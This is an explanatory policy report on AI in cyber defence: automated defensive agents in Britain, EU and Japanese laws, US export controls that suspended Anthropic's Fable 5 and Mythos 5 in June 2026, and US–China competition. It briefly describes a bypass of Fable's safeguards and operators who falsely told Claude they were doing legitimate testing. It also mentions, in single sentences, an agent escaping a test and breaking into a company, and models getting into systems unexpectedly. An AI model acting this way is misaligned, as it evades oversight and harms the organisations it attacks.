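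The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides for an alert system of national and cross-border centres, which are supposed to use AI and data analysis to spot threats and warn each other. The law relies on people to respond to attacks, and sets up a reserve of private security companies that can help a member state after a serious one. The European Commission has given the EU's cyber agency €36 million to run the reserve.

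Japan's active cyber defence law of May 2025 allows the government to collect certain internet traffic data and lets the police and armed forces break into servers that attackers are using and disable them. Automatic filters must pick out technical data, such as internet addresses, so that officials do not read the content of messages. An independent body normally has to approve an operation beforehand, but in an emergency the authorities may act first and report afterwards. The law does not depend on AI, but any fast defence will face the same problem of getting approval in time.

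### When the defence causes the outage

Defenders, unlike attackers, have to worry about breaking the systems they work on. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, says the main obstacle to automated defence is usually organisational politics rather than technology. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up.

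The decision a blue agent faces can be written as a small formula. Suppose p is the probability that an alarm is real, L is the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once pays on average when:

p > C / (C + L)

The figures here are invented. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake might cost £200, and stopping a real intruder there might save £20,000, so the agent should act if the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Shutting down a hospital's patient records by mistake might cost £500,000, and stopping a real attack might save £1 million, so the agent should be at least 33 per cent sure. If a member of staff can check the alarm within minutes, waiting for the check may still avoid most of the loss. If acting at once would save only £50,000 more, the agent should be at least 91 per cent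 sure before it shuts the records down.

This supports the NCSC's approach of ranking defensive actions by risk and automating the safest first. The safest are often tasks where the AI advises a person and changes nothing itself. Chismon wants more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk. For example, if an AI system could show from traffic logs that it had identified every route customers used into an organisation's network, the organisation could close the unused routes without disrupting anyone.

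However, even a very reliable system will make many mistakes at national scale. If agents took 100,000 actions a day and 99.9 per cent were right, they would still make 100 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, but some could affect a hospital or a power company.

Mistakes do more damage when they happen in many places at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Cyber Shield should be less exposed to such failures if organisations control their own agents and choose between different companies' tools. But if most of those tools run on the same few AI models, they may all mistake the same harmless event for a threat.

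National blocking carries a similar risk. Russia's filter against Twitter also slowed unrelated sites. If a British system blocked sites automatically, a wrongly blocked business would need a quick way to appeal to a person who could reverse the decision.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for such mistakes. For example, a blue agent at a hospital might receive a false warning from another organisation's agent and disconnect the appointment system. The hospital set the agent's limits, a company built the agent, the NCSC ran the platform that carried the warning, and the other organisation raised the alarm, so each could blame the others. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says the wrong defensive action in a medical or industrial system can do as much damage as the attack. He lists clear accountability for automated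 decisions among the conditions for success.

Estonia's doctrine would address part of this by giving defenders legal authority in advance. That protects a defender who disconnects a system for good reasons, but it does not compensate a patient whose appointment is cancelled as a result. The British Budget includes early work on a "regulatory deployment sandbox", which usually means a setting where companies can try new technology under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could show which mistakes are common and expensive before anyone writes permanent liability rules.

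### Old systems and slow repairs

Cyber Shield will have to protect many old machines. The British government's action plan, published in January 2026, estimates that old systems make up about 28 per cent of the government's technology, according to techUK. Manufacturers have stopped issuing patches for some of these, so an agent can report a flaw but has no patch to install. At best, it can isolate the machine, if the service can run without the connection.

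Patching has also become more urgent. Nortal cites figures from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, that put the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at around two months in 2018–19 and five days by 2023. These averages cover only the small minority of known flaws that attackers exploited, but defenders often cannot tell in advance which flaws those will be. An organisation that installs patches once a month will be late for many of them, however quickly its red agent finds them.

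Finding more flaws does not help if nobody fixes them. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Computer Weekly whether the findings of a national scanner would be dealt with or "simply disappear into the abyss". That will probably vary by organisation. A ministry with a good security team may clear its list in a week, while a small hospital trust might have one person to read 400 reports. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio expects old infrastructure and patching schedules to stop cyber defence from running at true machine speed. He also doubts that public bodies can afford to keep paying for AI on this scale.

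Some critics think Cyber Shield is aimed at the wrong weaknesses. Michael Jepson, who leads security testing at the company CybaVerse, says his team commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced two-factor authentication and badly configured systems. In his view, many organisations are breached through process failures that an AI agent would not flag. He may underestimate the agents, since a red agent could try common passwords or detect a login page without two-factor authentication. But it would struggle to discover or stop a whole department sharing one account.

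The NCSC largely agrees with the critics about the basics. According to techUK, it thinks automated repair will help but cannot fix insecure foundations, and that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI defence while those with old technology become more attractive targets. The NCSC's long-term answer is software that prevents whole classes of flaw. For example, some newer programming languages prevent the memory errors that have long been common in C programs. Replacing the software organisations use now will take many years.

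Britain also subsidises Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations with basic protections in place, but on a small scale. A £2.4 million fund gives small businesses 75 per cent off, cutting the price to between £80 and £125 before tax. Each discount is therefore worth £240 to £375, so the fund would pay for roughly 6,400 to 10,000 certificates if all of it went on discounts. Britain has more than five million small businesses, and although many are one-person firms with little to attack, the fund would still reach only a small share of the rest.

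### Duties and dates

When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the extension of the pilots in October, he also promised to examine stronger legal protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even a duty to report AI incidents was only under consideration and might apply only to the victims.

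Narayan had said in the same speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers also point to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords and would bring more sectors under cyber regulation. The bill does not address Polo's criticism. It could require a company that runs an essential service to protect itself better, but that would not oblige an AI developer to report that its agent had escaped from a test and broken into that company. The government has said it will look at how to report such incidents and near misses, but it has not yet decided.

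In July Cyber Shield had a blueprint and no published budget, and by November it had £60 million. But after the Budget, James Mackay of the security training company MetaCompliance said that nobody yet knew when the tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, also thinks the success of Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre will depend on execution as well as technology.

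Peter Haigh, who wrote the July outline for the NCSC, had already acknowledged "significant delivery challenges" and said that government could not build the system alone. These are fair reasons not to promise a date for autonomous repair, which depends on unsolved research, but weaker reasons for giving no dates at all. The NCSC could say when it expects to begin trials of the first blue agents in a given sector, or how quickly ministries should fix the flaws that red agents find.

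The plan relies on industry to build the defensive tools, but in November techUK, which represents many of the companies that might build them, was still asking the government how its members could take part.

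## What happens when a government controls who may use the strongest models?

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its strongest models for every customer in the world, because the US government had restricted who could use them. The effect was much wider than when Microsoft cut off Nayara, which left one company without email for a few days. The government used export control law, which requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods or knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS first controlled the chips that train AI models, then the models' parameters. In June the Commerce Department also restricted the use of a model running on Anthropic's own service.

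### Chips and weights

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment that makes them, to buyers in China. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips and only a few companies can make them, so a country that cannot buy them will find it hard to keep up. But companies can design chips that fall just under the limits. Nvidia sold Chinese customers one with slower connections to other chips until the United States closed that gap in October 2023. The United States also extended the controls to countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China.

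A finished model is much easier to move than a warehouse of chips because its parameters, or weights, are a file. Anyone with a copy can use the model without training it. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled weights for the first time. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. A company training a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

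The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, got preferential access to chips and could expect BIS to approve their licences. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced near-total restriction. All other countries could import only a limited amount of computing power and could expect BIS to refuse a licence for controlled weights.

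The rule reached beyond American companies. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company that had trained its own model on chips under US control would have needed an American licence to give the model to another company in China. It is hard to see how American officials would have enforced this, or even found out about the transfer.

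BIS exempted models with published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the largest open-weight model, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a bigger one. But the controls would cover fewer closed models each time somebody published a larger open-weight one. The threshold also didn't measure danger, so a small model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities could be exempt while a larger one used mostly for translation was controlled.

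BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold, so the immediate argument was mostly about chips. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes a technology trade group's warning that the rule would discourage the use of American technology and an Nvidia vice president's claim that it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Both spoke for companies that stood to lose sales. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

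### Eighteen days in June

The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had added strong safeguards to stop people using Fable for cyber attacks, among other things.

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before the company let any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

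Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. A French engineer working in Chicago looks much like any other customer there, and hundreds of employees of different nationalities may share one company's account. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task.

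The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might use the models (cited in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Public reports also suggested that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

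Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration of the method, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. The company conceded that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such tricks, but argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model.

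That is a strong objection if officials had only the evidence Anthropic saw. But they may have had more, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was proportionate without seeing the government's evidence.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable, the model most customers had been using. Four days later Commerce ended the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

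OpenAI restricted its next model without receiving a letter. On the day of the second letter, the company announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, although the think tank is a persistent critic of the administration and OpenAI had other reasons to keep officials happy, including its defence contracts.

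### Can using a model be an export?

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not cover. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, but it had never before issued one covering all foreigners everywhere.

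American law already treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. A company in Texas that shows controlled technical drawings to an Iranian employee has "exported" them to Iran. This explains why the letter could mention foreigners in the United States. But the employee can learn from the drawings how to make something, whereas a Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's parameters.

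Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item. BIS had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server does not receive an export, as long as the software itself does not move. The whole cloud industry has relied on these opinions. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power, though they might instead have wanted to remove doubt about an existing one.

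One of the two legal grounds in the letter fits the government's stated worry better than it fits the order. It lets BIS act when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That worry has some basis, since a group linked to the Chinese state had already used Claude to spy in the GTG-1002 campaign. But BIS used this provision about particular countries to support an order that also stopped a Canadian from using a model to draft a contract. The other ground, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, is broader.

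Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order within weeks, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, whether such an order is lawful could remain unsettled until Commerce issues another one.

Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security said it was unclear why Commerce had treated Anthropic's models differently from its competitors'. The delay to GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against this theory because it shows that officials were also worried about OpenAI's models, although they made only a request to OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order.

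### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to handle such cases by agreement. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also created the clearinghouse for software flaws. For new models, it set up a procedure with several steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
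2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

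The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as is often described, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness.

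Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed one on Anthropic. It used separate legal powers, so the two documents do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will consider both.

The White House discussed a detailed framework with companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Most public details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources said that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which of their employees could use it and keep detailed logs. The framework excluded open-weight models and did not restrict them after release.

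Secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a published test would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify keeping the rules secret from the companies that have to follow them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. A small developer might not learn that its model was covered until investors and customers had planned for the launch. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

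### The rules after November

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinds the diffusion framework, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule covers chips and the computing power they provide. It does not limit who may use an American model.

| What needed a licence | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
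|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | October 2022 | In force, with later changes |
| Weights of the largest closed models | January 2025 | Never enforced, rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
| Use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreigners | 12 June 2026 | Ended on 30 June 2026 |
| Chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries | 19 November 2026 | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

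Chinese companies could previously avoid the chip controls by renting chips abroad. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a company from China, or another restricted country, with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company. BIS also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

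BIS attached the condition to a physical chip, which it clearly has the power to control. This avoided the legal difficulty of the June letter, because a court would not have to decide whether using a remote computer is an export.

The limit will hinder training much more than use. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of about 16 such chips, so a company could run more than 40 copies without exceeding the limit. That many copies of an existing open-weight model would be a great help to a Chinese intelligence service that wanted to attack foreign networks.

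Access to closed American models now depends on voluntary arrangements, backed by the threat of another private letter. In September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, when the accord's first deadlines fall, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is meant to stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems unexpectedly. It doesn't cover whether foreign users, such as a hospital in Norway, can count on access to the models.

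### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that many global networks grow around a few hubs, so trade makes countries less equally dependent on each other than people often assume. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others, either by cutting them off (the chokepoint effect) or by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect).

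Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

To use a hub on its territory as a chokepoint, a state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. Farrell and Newman thought the United States could spy through the internet companies it hosted but lacked the institutions to use them as chokepoints. The dispute over the June letter is about whether it now has such institutions for AI. Anthropic complied within hours, even though the legal basis was doubtful, so the chokepoint worked in practice before any court had examined the letter.

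The June case was about exclusion, but frontier models could also serve as a panopticon. A ministry that asks an American model to look for flaws in its software has to send that software to an American company. Anthropic says in its statement that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. That is a sensible precaution, and nothing in the statement suggests that intelligence agencies see the data. But American courts can order American companies to hand over records, and a list of another country's unpatched flaws would be very useful to a spy.

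The comparison with SWIFT has a limit. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it gains little by moving to a rival that nobody else has joined. A hospital that checks its code with a model gets the same benefit whether or not other hospitals use that model, so it can switch as soon as it finds another that is good enough. The cost of building a rival protects the American hub only as long as the rivals are clearly worse.

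### Encryption, hacking tools and satellites

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software away from foreigners. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but usually had to weaken the version they exported, often to keys of 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days using spare computers at his institute.

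US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Programmers abroad wrote their own, using published research. Supporters of the American programmer Phil Zimmermann printed the source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, because the rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers overseas then scanned it back into computers. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that source code could be protected speech, though their court later agreed to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

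The weak export versions were meant to make foreigners easier to spy on, but they also left a vulnerability at home that outlasted the policy. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break. The affected websites included some run by the American government.

Encryption controls failed because anyone with the code had the whole product. The same is true of open-weight models, which the White House framework does not restrict. But users of a closed model have no copy to share, and a rival developer needs a lot of money to build an equivalent. The government can therefore control a closed model more tightly than it controlled encryption, at least until somebody publishes a model of similar strength or steals the weights.

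The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls, shows how hard it is to define a dangerous tool. In 2013 its members added to their control list software that creates, delivers or controls "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When BIS published a draft American version in 2015, security companies protested that they might need a licence to tell a colleague in another country about a flaw. BIS withdrew the draft. In 2017 the members agreed exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, but the American rule did not take effect until March 2022.

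The same difficulty appeared in June. If Anthropic described the bypass accurately, the worrying behaviour was Fable reading code and fixing its flaws, which is what defenders want a model to do. Wassenaar's members dealt with this by asking what the user intended. A model's developer can check intent only roughly, and the GTG-1002 operators falsely told Claude they were doing legitimate testing.

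Wassenaar controls also depend on the governments that grant the licences. Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker, in 2016. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its defence ministry continued to license exports by NSO Group, whose spyware was later found on journalists' phones. China is not a member either. Even if American controls on models worked perfectly, foreign customers could still go to a Chinese developer.

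Satellite navigation is the best guide to how allies might respond to such controls. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. It then stopped but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars, and they stress that Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. American assurances were not enough, because a later president could break them.

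But Galileo, which European governments approved in 2002, did not offer its first services until late 2016. The threat of denial ended the United States' monopoly, but it drove few users away from GPS, which remained popular throughout. Most phones now combine several systems.

A substitute for a frontier model would be easier to start on than a substitute for a satellite navigation system, but harder to keep up to date. Countries can start at once with open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, whereas satellites have to be built and launched. But a navigation satellite is still useful after ten years, while a frontier model may be out of date in one, so a government that wants its own has to keep paying for new ones. Most countries would therefore find it easier to get a usable substitute than to match the American frontier.

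### What a head start is worth

The strongest reason to restrict a new model is that defenders can use the delay to find and patch flaws. In the earlier calculation, attackers did far worse when only the defender's search sped up.

However, the delay has to be longer than the time it takes to install a patch. Suppose defenders with a strong model need about five weeks on average to find a given flaw, and another five weeks to patch it. In 30 days they would not finish patching even a flaw they found on the first day. In six months they would find and patch about 98 per cent of the flaws. An organisation that took five months to install each patch would manage only about 57 per cent in that time, because it would have to find a flaw in the first month to patch it before the six months ended.

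Judging by these illustrative numbers, the government's 30 days are probably useful mainly for testing the model and deciding who should get it next. The benefit to defenders depends on how long trusted partners have the model before everyone else. For GPT-5.6, only 12 days passed between the limited release and the reported approval for a general one. Project Glasswing's partners had perhaps half a year of early access.

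The other argument for restrictions, that they deny the model to hostile states, holds only if a developer can identify its customers. A Chinese intelligence officer can use a stolen identity or a front company in Ohio, so a ban based on nationality is likely to stop honest foreigners, who give their real names, more reliably than spies. Spies lost access in June only because everyone did. Restricting a model to a short list of known organisations, as the second letter did for Mythos, avoids this problem but shuts out most defenders.

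Denying an adversary access to a closed model also works only temporarily, because the adversary can expect to download something similar within the year. A delay of a few months can still matter during a crisis, or while defenders repair a flaw in a widely used program, but it is a weak basis for a permanent policy. Officials have also considered limits on Chinese open-weight models, but an American law could not stop foreign spies from using copies they already have.

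### Allies, and the incentive to leave

Defenders in allied countries suffer most of the harm. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in these countries lost access in June without warning or any right to compensation. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the directive at first made no exception for allies. When the government began to make exceptions, the organisations it approved for Mythos were American.

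This can hurt the United States too, because it shares networks with other countries and uses their software. If Canadian power companies cannot find their flaws as quickly as attackers can, American companies connected to the same grid are less safe. If a German company cannot use the best model to check its industrial controllers, the controllers it sells to factories in Ohio will contain flaws that the model would have found.

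Restrictions also give customers a reason to leave. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against another shutdown. In June, however, the order overrode their commercial interests within a day.

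It is too early to know how many customers will leave. A single interruption of less than three weeks may persuade few companies to give up the best product available, and GPS users did not rush to leave either. Repeated interruptions would probably have a much larger effect, particularly on governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which have to plan for the worst case. They would benefit from keeping a second model ready, even if they continue to use the American one.

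Some critics want the government to keep this power. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It fears that a president could otherwise secretly reward friends and punish enemies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model.

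A published law could also make access more predictable for allies. It might guarantee that approved defenders in allied countries get a model at the same time as American defenders, or that they keep access for a fixed period after any withdrawal. Either promise would reduce allies' incentive to stop relying on American models, without giving adversaries anything. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

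## Is there a US–China race, and how durable is a lead?

American officials call the contest a race, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In June 2026 Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching America's frontier models, according to The Cipher Brief. The Chinese government prefers to talk about cooperation, though it has said since 2017 that it wants China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It presents itself as a victim of American hacking and denies attacking anyone.

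*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) suggests that an arms race may start when a government bases its decisions on how its power in AI compares with a rival's. Some decisions on both sides fit that description. The United States restricts chip exports partly to hold China back, and fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence was one reason for the June directive on Anthropic's models. But American developers would probably be building stronger models for their paying customers even if China had no AI industry, and the two states spied on each other's networks long before language models existed. The contest over chips and models can fairly be called a race. The term fits hacking less well, because each side would probably continue even if the other fell behind.

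### What each side is documented to be doing

The US military's Cyber Command, which shares a commander with the NSA, has a good deal of freedom to act. A classified presidential memorandum of 2018 let the defence secretary approve many operations that had needed agreement across the government. In 2025 Congress gave the military $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific, the region that includes China. In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the US government promises to use both offensive and defensive operations against adversaries. The best public count of offensive operations is 231 in 2011, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

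The NSA also works with frontier models. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that American intelligence agencies had early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic's staff work with the NSA. This is striking because the NSA belongs to the department that designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The article does not describe the work. The NSA protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds flaws is useful for either job, so a reasonable guess is that the agency uses the models for both.

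China divides its cyber operations among its armed forces, the Ministry of State Security and private contractors. Internal documents leaked in 2024 show that one contractor, i-Soon, hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence customers. The best-known recent cases are GTG-1002, known for its use of AI, and Volt Typhoon, known for keeping access to American infrastructure. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. This second-hand account deserves some caution because Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues in the same document that America needs "cyber overmatch".

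Much more is publicly known about Chinese use of AI than about American use, mainly because American companies and agencies publish what they catch. A Chinese group that uses Claude leaves records with Anthropic, whereas outsiders are unlikely to find out if the NSA runs a model on its own computers. The lack of public American cases is therefore not evidence of American restraint.

### The Heavenly Sword and the Dragon Saber

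The most prominent Chinese answer to Mythos came from 360 Security Technology, one of the country's largest cybersecurity companies. On 24 June 2026 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, one that automates defence and the response to intrusions.

The Chinese company 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 per cent (The Straits Times, *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). The rest may be real flaws that nobody had checked yet, duplicates or mistakes. Reuters could not verify either number. The company gave no comparable figure for Yitianzhen, a defensive tool, which is harder to judge from outside because somebody would have to attack a network it was protecting.

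An earlier claim by the same company did get some outside scrutiny. In the spring, 360 said that a system of cooperating AI agents had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them severe, and had helped it win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. One was a flaw in Microsoft Office that had supposedly gone unnoticed for eight years. But SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that Microsoft had credited another of the flaws, in Windows, to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thought the system was significant but closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the search, than to Mythos.

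Anthropic's claims deserve the same scrutiny as 360's. When Anthropic had announced thousands of flaws, the public vulnerability catalogue credited it with only a few dozen. But outsiders have since used its model, Mythos. Mozilla said Mythos helped it find more than 270 flaws in Firefox, and AISI ran the model on its own cyber ranges. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* points out that no similar outside evidence exists for 360's tools.

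Zhou estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, but said 360 makes up for this by combining models with security expertise and automated tools. This is plausible in principle, and Booz Allen also thinks the whole system of model, tools and surrounding software matters more than the model alone. However, only a test could show whether 360 has closed the gap this way.

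Zhou justified building the tools by warning of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan the software China runs on while China could not scan theirs. The danger is real, but he leaves out that China benefits when Americans report the flaws they find. Chinese offices use Windows and Chinese programmers use Linux, so when an American company reports a flaw in either, Chinese users get the patch too. China loses only if Americans keep the flaws they find secret, whether in shared software or in Chinese products.

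### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. An agency that finds or buys a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have about a week to declare an interest. The Treasury might want banks protected, for example, while the CIA wants to keep using the flaw. A board of officials weighs how widely Americans use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it provides and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within another week or so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

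In the 2023 financial year the government disclosed 39 flaws under this process, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not say how many it was still keeping secret. The rules also exempt some flaws, including those that foreign partners share on condition of secrecy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the process strikes a sensible balance between disclosing flaws and keeping them secret.

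It was also designed for the number of flaws that human researchers find. If an AI system gave the NSA 3,000 flaws in a month, a board could not discuss each one. Officials would need a general rule, such as reporting every flaw in widely used software unless an agency objects, and the choice of rule would matter more than any single meeting.

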